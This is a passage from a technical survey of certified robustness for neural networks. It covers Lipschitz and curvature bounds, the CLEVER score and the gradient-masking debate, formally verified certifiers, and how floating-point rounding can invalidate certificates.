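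Yujia Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, made local bounds fast enough to use during training. They remove the weight-matrix rows and columns for units whose output is constant in the ball, then multiply the norms of the remaining matrices. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* reports that, at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, the best variant of this method reached certified accuracies of 60.7% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 58.4% and 22.4% for a method by Leino and colleagues that uses the global product. Training also differed, so the local bound may not account for the whole gain.

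Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, propagate bounds through the network's derivatives as well as its outputs. The LipLT paper questions whether local constants of either kind have any advantage for certification. Bound propagation can also bound the margin directly over the ball, and the LipLT paper notes that this can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

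Sharifi and Fazlyab developed a local version of LipLT in which every unit has its own range of slopes. Global LipLT uses a straight line whose slope is the midpoint of the range, but when the ranges differ between units, this choice can make the bound worse than the plain product. In their example with two hidden units, the product gives 6.22 and the midpoint gives 6.55. They prove that using half of each unit's steepest slope never gives a worse bound than the product, and here it gives 6.08. An optimizer found lines that give 5.96, almost the lowest possible bound for those slope ranges.

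Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute the exact local constant for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*. Their method, LipMIP, gives every uncertain unit an on-off variable and passes the problem to an integer-programming solver. As Luo and colleagues note, the kinks of ReLU need special treatment. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1. But at x = 0, software reports a gradient of 0 if it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and a gradient of 2 if it sets that slope to 1. LipMIP instead allows every slope between 0 and 1 at a kink.

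The solver may have to check up to 2ⁿ patterns for n uncertain units, as complete verifiers may also have to. If such a search is feasible, a complete verifier is usually the better choice for certification because it determines whether the prediction can change, while even the exact local L may not be enough to determine this.

### The Hessian of a network

For β, the starting point is a formula for the Hessian that Singla and Feizi derived in their paper on curvature certificates. It has one term for each hidden layer k:

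∇²f(x) = Σₖ Jₖᵀ Dₖ Jₖ

The matrix Jₖ holds the derivatives of the inputs to layer k's units with respect to x. Dₖ is diagonal, and its entry for each unit is the activation function's second derivative times the derivative of the score with respect to that unit's output. A unit therefore adds a lot of curvature if its input is very sensitive to x, its activation function bends sharply at that input, and the score is very sensitive to its output. Jₖ appears twice because a change in the unit's input changes the activation function's slope and is also multiplied by that slope.

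Replacing each factor with its largest possible value gives a bound for all inputs:

β ≤ h Σₖ rₖ² Sₖ

Here h is the maximum absolute value of the activation function's second derivative, which is 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77 for tanh. The number rₖ is the product of the spectral norms up to layer k, and Sₖ is an upper bound on how strongly the score depends on any one unit in layer k. For activation functions with slopes below 1, such as sigmoid, rₖ and Sₖ also include a factor of the maximum slope for each activation layer they span.

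The tanh example has one hidden layer, with r = 3 and S = 1, so β is at most 0.77 × 9 = 6.93. This bound is exact, because the Hessian reaches that norm at x₁ ≈ 0.22. Only the largest output weight affects it, whereas the product bound on L was too high because it used the output weights' length, √2.

Singla and Feizi use a tighter bound for networks with one hidden layer, where the second derivatives of the activation functions are the only part of the Hessian that varies with x. They set each second derivative to the extreme that raises the curvature most to limit upward curvature, and to the extreme that lowers it most to limit downward curvature.

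Tight bounds are harder to obtain for deeper networks. To compute Sₖ, Singla and Feizi multiply the absolute values of the later weight matrices, so positive and negative paths can no longer cancel. For random Gaussian weights in layers of 1,024 units, scaled so that each layer's spectral norm is about 2, each additional layer multiplies a typical entry of this product by about 25.

Their results for sigmoid networks with ordinary training on MNIST show a steep decline with depth. The table compares average certified radii with those of CROWN, a method based on bound propagation:

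| Layers | Curvature certificate | CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 |

The CROWN radii are also proven, so the four-layer network is robust to an average distance of at least 0.195. The curvature certificate guarantees only about a fortieth of that distance, so most of its decline must come from the bound on β and the certificate built on it, not from a loss of robustness. Part of the drop between two and three layers comes from the switch to the looser formula.

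### The curvature recursion

Entesari and colleagues bound β by adding one layer at a time. Let L and β be the constants of the network so far, and let L_layer and β_layer be those of the next layer. Then

β_new = β_layer × L² + L_layer × β

By the chain rule, the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) of the extended network is the next layer's Jacobian times the current network's Jacobian. If the input moves a distance d, the next layer's input moves by at most L × d, so that layer's Jacobian changes by at most β_layer × L × d. Multiplying this change by the current network's Jacobian, whose norm is at most L, gives the first term. The current network's Jacobian also changes by at most β × d, and the next layer multiplies that change by at most L_layer, which gives the second term.

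The recursion needs a curvature constant for each layer. For a layer that applies an activation function to Wx, Entesari and colleagues multiply the activation's largest second derivative by the spectral norm of W and the length of W's longest row. The hidden layer of the example has curvature 0.77 × 3 × 3 = 6.93. The output layer is linear, so its curvature is zero and it only multiplies the bound by its norm, √2. This gives 9.80, while the true value is 6.93. They recover the exact value by treating the hidden and output layers as one block and the entries of its Jacobian as one long vector.

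The recursion is looser on this example, but it covers more networks than Singla and Feizi's formula. It handles skip connections and several outputs at once, and it doesn't require writing out the matrices of convolution layers. On a six-layer MNIST network trained with a curvature penalty, it led to larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's bound.

Depth matters a great deal unless each layer's Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Take ten layers that each have Lipschitz constant s and curvature c:

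| s | Bound on L | Bound on β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10c |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 38c |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 524,000c |

With s = 2, the last layer contributes half of the total because its curvature is multiplied by the squared Lipschitz constant of the nine layers before it, which is 512² ≈ 262,000. The curvature c also probably grows with s. For a tanh layer, it can reach 0.77s², which is 3.08 for s = 2.

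The Lipschitz bound of 1,024 and the smoothness bound of 524,000c certify similar radii. The smoothness radius shrinks roughly with the square root of β, which offsets the squaring in the bound on β. For a margin with these constants, value 2 and gradient norm 1, the Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of 0.0020. The smoothness bound certifies 0.0028 if c = 1 and 0.0016 if c = 3.08. Both radii are tiny because both bounds multiply the same layer constants.

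A certificate at x requires only anchored constants, so part of the growth is avoidable. Entesari and colleagues prove that, for these constants, one of the two factors L in the recursion can be replaced with the norm of the Jacobian at x, which is often much smaller. If that norm were 1 after every layer in the ten-layer example with s = 2, the bound on β would fall from 524,000c to 5,120c.

### Local bounds on the Hessian

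Restricting the input to a small ball can lower β more than it lowers L. Around the point (1, 0), the first unit of the tanh example is nearly saturated. Within 0.1 of this point, the largest gradient norm is 1.00 instead of 3.16, and the largest Hessian norm is 0.32 instead of 6.93.

Singla and Feizi tried a local bound on deeper networks by limiting the slopes and second derivatives of all units to the values possible near the input, but found no significant improvement over the global bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab keep the same formula for the Hessian and bound its parts more carefully. They use bound propagation to limit each unit's second derivative separately, and they replace the product of norms for the part of the network before each hidden layer with local LipLT, which can also bound the part after that layer.

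One experiment compared ways of computing these Lipschitz constants on 200 random networks with 2 to 11 layers, six inputs and 32 units per hidden layer. Local LipLT fell between the product of norms and LipSDP in both speed and accuracy of the Hessian bound.

Tightening the Lipschitz constant reduces β substantially because the constant is squared in the formula for β. In the quadrotor experiment described earlier, LipSDP produced the tighter constants that halved the number of branches, and local LipLT produced the looser ones. With the product of norms, at the same tolerance of 0.01, the method needed 1.67 million branches and 711 seconds, more than three times the branches and almost four times the time needed with LipSDP. Computing the constants took 0.06 seconds for the product, 0.16 for local LipLT and 7.4 for LipSDP, so LipSDP saved far more time than it added. On the smaller double-integrator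 controller, with 20 hidden units, LipSDP saved hardly any branches compared with LipLT, and it lengthened the whole run from 0.53 to 1.36 seconds.

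## Constants that are not valid bounds: sampling, unfinished computation and rounding

A certificate depends on its constant being an upper bound. If the margin is 2 and the true Lipschitz constant is 4, the certified radius should be 0.5, but an estimate of 2.5 raises it to 0.8, and the calculation looks just as valid. Sampling, algorithms that stop early and software bugs can all produce constants that are too small. Even with a correct constant, a certificate can fail, because the proof may assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds almost every operation.

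### What a sampled maximum proves

The easiest way to estimate L on a ball is to compute the gradient norm at many random points and keep the largest, G. Like the gradient norm at x, G is a lower bound on L, so

m/L ≤ m/G

A sampled lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant can rule out a certificate based on that constant. Suppose we need a radius of 0.5, the margin is 2, and sampling the ball of radius 0.5 gives a lower bound of G = 10. The local Lipschitz constant can then certify a radius of at most 2/10 = 0.2. An anchored constant or another kind of certificate might still reach 0.5.

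Like m/g, m/G is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. In the steep-step tanh example, G is close to zero unless a sample lands near the step. In ReLU networks, G may not even be a lower bound on L, because software can report false gradients at kinks. Random points rarely hit a kink exactly, but a test image with many zero pixels may.

### How CLEVER works

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to improve on the sampled maximum by extrapolating from it. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) takes these steps for one input and one competing class:

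1. Draw 1,024 random points uniformly from the ball of radius R = 5 around the input.
2. Compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each point, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima from 512,000 gradients.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, and use its upper end point, a, as the estimate of L.
5. Report the smaller of m/a and R as the score.

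For a score that covers every competing class, the method repeats this for each class and keeps the smallest result.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. One of its theorems covers the maximum of a growing number of independent draws. If its distribution, suitably rescaled, settles down to a limit, that limit belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end point. The probability that a maximum is at most y is

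exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

where b sets the spread and c the shape. Gradient norms in the ball can't exceed L, so Weng and colleagues conclude that this family applies and that a is L. The argument has a gap, because the maxima of a bounded quantity can also follow one of the other families, the Gumbel, if values near the limit are rare enough.

They also tested the fit statistically, and for nearly all images the test did not reject it. But the test covers only the sampled maxima. If a steep region fills a millionth of the ball, 512,000 random points have about a 60% chance of missing it entirely, and the sampled maxima may still fit the curve perfectly.

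Uniform sampling also leaves most distances untested. In n dimensions, the share of a ball's volume that lies within 99% of its radius is 0.99ⁿ. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so with a radius of 5, practically all the sampled points lie between 4.95 and 5 from the image. On the paper's convolutional CIFAR-10 network, an attack changed the prediction at an average distance of 0.195.

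The score isn't a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, because in the paper's own results it sometimes exceeds the distance at which an attack succeeded. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the score exceeded the Euclidean distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack found for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small. On two other ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the attack distance for at most 4% of images. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average attack distance was 0.262.

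An older method that samples slopes between pairs of points did far worse, averaging 4.95 on the same test. In 3,072 dimensions, a line between two random points rarely runs in the steepest direction. CLEVER avoids this problem by using gradients, and its average score was below the attack distance in most of the comparisons.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. It is hard to detect. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that researchers who suspect it usually have to design a stronger attack, which takes time, and it is often not obvious how to do so.

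Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. It rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels:

h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

Ordinary 8-bit images already lie on these levels, so the network classifies them as before and remains just as vulnerable to attacks that use such images. But the gradient is now zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random points almost surely miss. CLEVER would therefore treat the margin as constant and give the network the highest possible score.

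A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a small fraction δ of the step. This makes the constant finite, but a random pixel value lands on a ramp with probability only δ. With 3,072 pixel values, 512,000 samples and a δ of 6 × 10⁻¹², the chance that any sample has a nonzero gradient is below 1%.

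Masking can also arise by accident. A sigmoid unit may saturate so far that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Goodfellow points out that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so someone who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the score is a tool for network designers, who know how their network processes its input. A designer who has added a staircase can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They tested this on 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network, using either JPEG compression or a reduction to 3 bits per colour channel as the masking step. The average scores were 19% to 28% lower than without the masking step, so masking did not inflate them.

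This deals with the staircase but not with the general objection. Goodfellow had already accepted that users who know about a masking step may be able to work around it, but masking that nobody has noticed is harder to handle. Weng and colleagues say that using logits protects CLEVER from saturation, but it does so only in the output layer, not in hidden layers. They also argue that random samples are likely to escape a flattened region around the image. That helps only if some of the samples land where the margin is steep.

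### The second-order score

The reply also introduced a version of CLEVER for twice-differentiable networks. It uses the smoothness certificate derived earlier, capped at the ball's radius. The formula needs the largest Hessian norm in the ball, which Weng and colleagues estimate by sampling points and applying the same extreme-value fit.

They compared the two scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10:

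| Competing class | Average first-order score | Average second-order score | Images where second-order is larger | Average attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

The second-order score did best against the runner-up class, which has the smallest margin. This fits the earlier finding that smoothness has the advantage at short distances. Weng and colleagues suggest that the second-order score is probably more accurate where it is larger. But it may also be larger because the sampling missed the sharpest curvature.

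Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER and other methods with exact constants from LipMIP on small networks and concluded that these methods don't give reliable estimates. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, cite that work as evidence that CLEVER may greatly underestimate L, even on small networks. They consider this worse than an overestimate because it hides a lack of robustness. Pin-Yu Chen co-wrote both CLEVER papers and later the GREAT Score paper, in which Li and colleagues agree that the CLEVER score is "not a certified local radius". The score may still help to compare networks if masking hasn't distorted it.

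A valid proof can use probability if the claim is probabilistic. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues aim to prove that, among pairs of inputs drawn from a generative model and less than r apart, at least a share 1 − ε satisfy the Lipschitz inequality, where ε is a probability, not a radius. Their method divides the generator's input space into boxes, computes a sound Lipschitz bound for each, and adds up the probability of the boxes whose bound is low enough. An attacker can still choose an input from the remaining share, or one the generator would never produce.

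### Power iteration stops below the true norm

A sound formula gives an unsound constant if its inputs are too low. The product of layer norms uses the spectral norm of every weight matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. Power iteration estimates this norm by starting with a random vector v and repeatedly replacing it with MᵀMv, which turns it towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches v, so it can never exceed the spectral norm.

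Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix itself with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After k steps, it computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes the square root k times to undo the squaring. For the matrix with 3 and 2 on its diagonal, whose spectral norm is 3, and a starting vector of (1, 1), the two methods give:

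| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

Stopping early leaves the Gram bound valid but looser, whereas it makes the power estimate too low. If the starting vector is (0, 1), power iteration stays at 2 forever. Errors also multiply across layers. If each of ten norms is 1% too low, their product is almost 10% too low and the radius is almost 11% too large. The second-order CLEVER score also has this weakness, because it computes each sampled Hessian norm by power iteration.

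### A formally verified certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Gram iteration in a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof. They wrote it in Dafny, a language with a built-in tool that checks programs against their specifications. The specification requires that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, no input within ε of the original changes the prediction.

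The program applies the margin certificate with pairwise constants, using exact fractions. To keep these fractions short, it cuts the matrix entries to 16 decimal places after each Gram step and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which approaches the root from above. The proof assumes a few standard facts, including that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

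A proof about the code matters because a correct theorem doesn't protect against bugs. Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable problems in the software that Leino and colleagues released with their work on globally robust networks:

- A mistake in how power iteration rescales its vectors made the Lipschitz constants far too small for layers with small weights.
- The final check certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius.
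- Rounding turned the constants of networks with very tiny weights into zero.

To exploit the first, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last, which leaves the network's outputs and true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The software then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Someone who publishes a network could use this method to make it look far more robust than it is.

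On networks without such tampering, sound norms lowered the certified percentage only slightly. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers and a radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified software. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% were robust. On a CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy was 35.95%, 0.22 percentage points below the unverified figure. The main drawback was time, since exact fractions made the one-off calculation take hours for CIFAR-10. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

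### Rounding in the deployed network

The Dafny proof covers a network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that such a network isn't a Lipschitz function. Its output can jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger constant can't make the certificate valid.

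The slack in a global Lipschitz bound might have been enough to absorb the rounding. Murray tested this on the verified certifier and the three image networks that Tobler and colleagues had used. The search moved a test image across the decision boundary, then repeatedly halved the interval back towards the original to find certified points very close to the boundary. It found 30 counterexamples for each network in float32, the usual 32-bit format. In each, the certifier had guaranteed a radius, but the rounded network gave a different label to a point within it. The radii depended on the number format:

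| Format | Largest relative error of one rounding | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The float32 radii are far too small to matter for images. In float16, the largest radius is about 3% of the 0.3 used for MNIST. Murray also searched ordinary 8-bit images for counterexamples at the usual radii and found none for the three float32 networks.

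The result changes if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer, and a compensating bias to the output layer. With exact arithmetic, the two almost cancel and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But float32 numbers just below one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding introduces large errors that the compensating bias does not remove. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of them at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates.

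### The corrected condition and its cost

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts two rounding allowances from the margin that the deployed network computes:

computed margin − Lε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0

The first allowance covers the difference between the computed and exact margins at x. The Lipschitz bound then limits how much the exact margin can change between x and any other point in the ball, and the second allowance covers rounding at that other point. With a margin of 2, L = 4 and ε = 0.49, the ordinary check passes by 0.04. If the allowances add up to 0.05, the corrected check fails.

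Murray computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, then adds new rounding error proportional to the size of its inputs. The condition also requires that no number in the calculation grows too large for the format. If the condition holds, the theorem covers every input in the ball that the format can represent.

The corrected certifier rejected all the known counterexamples. In float64 it lost no certificates compared with exact arithmetic. In float32 the cost in certified accuracy was usually small:

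| Test set | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Corrected for float32 | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

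The last column uses a second run of the network in float64 to measure the size of the rounding errors and internal values. The result is still a proof because Murray adds bounds on the float64 run's error and on how much the values can change within the ball.

Without these measurements, the CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy. The 62-class EMNIST network loses less than one percentage point with the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The rounding allowance grows with the norm of the input, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius ε. The input norm is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε on EMNIST.

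The corrected method certifies nothing in float16. The error bound for a layer depends on the layer's number of inputs times the relative error of one rounding, and is useful only if this product is far below 1. For a layer that takes a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the product is 1.5. The bound assumes that rounding errors add up in the worst possible way, so this result doesn't show that float16 networks are fragile. Many accelerators multiply in float16 but add up the products in float32, and Murray suggests that modelling this could make certificates possible.

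Murray also cut most of the time needed to compute sound norms. Gram iteration in float64, with a proven allowance for its rounding errors, took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network instead of tens of hours, and its bounds matched the exact-fraction results to about ten digits. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

The theorem requires activation functions that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU. This excludes tanh, sigmoid and softplus, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the networks for which smoothness certificates are designed. Zhou and colleagues compute Lipschitz constants for such networks using intervals whose ends always round outwards, which keeps rounding errors from making the constants too small. But their method splits the input region along every dimension at once, which limits it to networks with few inputs,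 and the constant applies to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the version computed with rounding.

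## Which activations and layers satisfy the assumptions

By the product rule, a chain of layers has a finite L if every layer has one. By the curvature recursion, it has a finite β if every layer has both constants. One unsuitable layer is usually enough to rule out a certificate:

| Component | L | β |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or convolutional layer | spectral norm | 0 |
| Batch normalization after training | largest scaling factor | 0 |
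| ReLU | 1 | none |
| Max-pooling, separate windows | 1 | none |
| Softplus with sharpness t | 1 | t/4 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| tanh | 1 | 0.77 |
| ELU | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Softmax | 0.5 | at most 1.5 |
| Layer normalization | none without a safeguard | none without a safeguard |
| Dot-product self-attention | none | none |

Luo and colleagues list the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions and softmax, and differentiating once more gives the smoothness constants. They also correct earlier papers that gave a Lipschitz constant of 1 for sigmoid and for softmax. Using 1 is still sound, but it makes the product of constants four times too large for each sigmoid layer, or 256 times too large over four layers.

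ELU is smooth only with the standard setting α = 1. It equals α(eᶻ − 1) for negative inputs, so with any other α its slope jumps from α to 1 at zero. GELU, which many transformers use, has slopes from about −0.13 to 1.13. Methods that assume slopes between 0 and 1 need a wider range for GELU, and the product-of-norms bound grows by a factor of 1.13 per layer, or about 4.3 over twelve layers.

Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window of pixels. If windows overlap, one pixel can change several outputs. With 3-by-3 windows placed two pixels apart, a pixel can belong to four windows, which raises the Lipschitz constant to √4 = 2. Max-pooling also has a kink wherever two values tie for the maximum, so a softplus network that contains it has no finite β in general. Average pooling is linear, so it has no kinks.

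A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which raises the Lipschitz bound from L to 1 + L and adds no curvature. For networks with more complicated branching, Luo and colleagues prove a bound that multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and then adds the products. Ten residual blocks in a row, each with a branch of constant 1, contain 2¹⁰ paths, so the bound is 1,024.

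### Normalization layers

Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. Both are fixed after training, so the layer is affine. Srinivas and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as the reciprocal of the smallest standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.01, the constant is 100, before any learned rescaling.

Layer normalization subtracts the input vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so its slope grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. For example, it maps (0.001, −0.001) to (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 1), which increases the distance between the two inputs 1,000 times. Software usually adds a small number, often 10⁻⁵, to the variance before taking the square root. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but it can still reach 1/√10⁻⁵ ≈ 316 per layer.

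### Why ReLU networks are not beta-smooth

Like |x|, a ReLU network has a finite L but no finite β, because its gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet. Hessians computed at random points do not reveal these jumps. They will almost surely all be zero, because the Hessian is zero inside each piece and undefined only at the kinks, which have zero volume.

The following margin has a single ReLU unit:

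m(x) = 1 − 10 · max(0, x − 0.1)

At x = 0 the margin is 1, and its slope and second derivative are both zero. Substituting g = 0 and β = 0 into the smoothness formula would certify any radius, even though the boundary is at 0.2. The slope changes by 10 at the kink, but the second derivatives on either side do not reflect that change. The Lipschitz certificate is still valid and, with L = 10, gives a radius of 0.1.

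Softplus turns the kink into a bend. If softplus of sharpness t replaces ReLU in this margin, the second derivative reaches 10 × t/4 in size, so β = 2.5t:

| Activation | β | Smoothness radius | Lipschitz radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, t = 10 | 25 | 0.150 | 0.069 | 0.154 |
| Softplus, t = 100 | 250 | 0.089 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Softplus, t = 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
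| ReLU | none | none | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The smoothness certificate is almost exact when the bend is gentle, but the Lipschitz certificate is better once the sharpness t exceeds about 80. Between t = 100 and t = 1,000, the function hardly changes, but the smoothness radius shrinks to less than a third of its value at t = 100.

These radii hold for the softplus network, not for the ReLU network it approximates. Softplus exceeds ReLU by at most log(2)/t, so at t = 100 replacing one with the other changes this margin by at most 0.07. In a deep network, such differences can grow as they pass through later layers. A certificate for the ReLU network would have to subtract a bound on their total effect from the margin.

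A very small t causes a different problem because softplus equals log(2)/t at zero, which tends to infinity as t shrinks. Srinivas and colleagues show that composing n softplus functions gives log(n + 1)/t at zero. Their "centered softplus" subtracts log(2)/t, which leaves L and β unchanged. For small t, it approaches the line z/2.

### Certificates that tolerate kinks

Singla and Feizi devised a separate method for ReLU networks. One general way around a kink is to replace the margin with a smooth function that never exceeds it. For any c > 0,

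max(0, z) ≤ (z + c)² / (4c)

With c = 0.1, the example satisfies m(x) ≥ 1 − 25x². This quadratic reaches zero at distance 0.2, so it certifies the exact distance to the boundary even though m has no finite β. The idea is simplest with one hidden layer, because in deeper networks one layer's quadratic bounds become inputs to the next layer's, doubling the polynomial's degree each time.

A certificate can also be restricted to the linear piece containing the network's input. As long as no unit switches on or off, the margin m falls at a rate of at most g. A unit with input z does not switch within a distance of |z|/‖∇z‖, and the smallest such distance over all units is the distance to the edge of the piece. The certified radius is the smaller of this distance and m/g. In the example, m/g is infinite but the unit switches at a distance of 0.1, so the radius is 0.1. In a network with thousands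 of units, one may switch very close to the network's input, which makes the radius tiny.

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, need only some of the units to keep their state. A ReLU unit that is off passes nothing on, so its weights cannot affect the slope until it switches on. Their property, sparse local Lipschitzness, involves a set of units that are off at x, a radius r within which they all stay off, and a Lipschitz constant l for the last hidden layer's outputs within that radius. If A is the weight matrix of the final layer, the certificate is

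radius = min( r, m / (2‖A‖ l) )

The number of off units is adjustable. Including units close to switching on removes more weights and lowers l, but also shrinks r. Yujia Huang and colleagues instead fix the ball before computing their local bounds. The factor of 2 is looser than necessary, since the earlier argument for Euclidean distance gives √2.

A margin with two units shows the benefit:

m(x) = 2 − max(0, 3x₁ − 3) − max(0, x₂ + 1)

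At (0, 0) the margin is 1, and the first unit stays off within distance 1. The slope in that ball is at most 1, so bounding the margin directly certifies a radius of 1, which is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The global Lipschitz constant, √10 ≈ 3.16, certifies a radius of only 0.32. Muthukumar and Sulam report a smaller gain on trained networks, with local constants typically two to three times lower than the global one. In their MNIST example, at most half of the units in each layer were on for any test image.

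### A limit on piecewise-linear networks

A Lipschitz certificate does not need the β that piecewise-linear networks lack, but piecewise linearity can still weaken it. Leino (2023) shows in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that this can happen even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. Around a corner of the decision boundary, the points at a fixed Euclidean distance form a curve. A Lipschitz certificate for a given radius covers the points where the margin exceeds a threshold, and in a piecewise-linear network the edge of that set consists of flat pieces, so it cannot match the curve.

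The margin max(x₁, x₂) has Lipschitz constant L = 1. Its boundary follows the negative halves of the two axes and has a corner at the origin. At (0.8, 0.8) the certificate gives a radius of 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at a distance of 1.13. This gap grows with the number of flat pieces that meet at the corner. Leino considers a cube of side ε next to a corner where d perpendicular pieces meet. The certificate for radius ε fails throughout the cube, although only the points within ε of the corner lack robustness. These points make up 79% of the square in two dimensions and 0.25% of the cube in ten.

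Leino calls a certification method complete for a class of functions if every decision boundary in the class can be implemented so that the method certifies exactly the robust points. Lipschitz certification is complete for Lipschitz functions in general, but not for piecewise-linear networks. Extra units help because many flat pieces can approximate a curve. In an experiment with two-dimensional data around a corner, two hidden units could represent an ideal boundary, but training needed 200 to reach nearly perfect certified accuracy. Leino warns that it is hard to extrapolate from this toy example. Training also rounds off the margin only where training points require it, so test points near other corners may remain uncertified.

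The result applies to deterministic certificates for Euclidean balls. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance from (0.8, 0.8) to the boundary is 0.8, so the certificate is exact. The limit still applies with MinMax, an activation that sorts pairs of values and is common in 1-Lipschitz networks. It does not apply to randomized smoothing, because averaging over noise produces curved boundaries.

Leino recommends developing activations that can produce curved margins, which is a different goal from keeping β small. Near the corner in the example, the ideal margin is the distance to the corner, √(x₁² + x₂²). Its curvature is one divided by that distance, so it has no finite β at the corner.

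### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own vector. A self-attention layer replaces every vector with a weighted average of all of them, multiplied by a learned matrix V:

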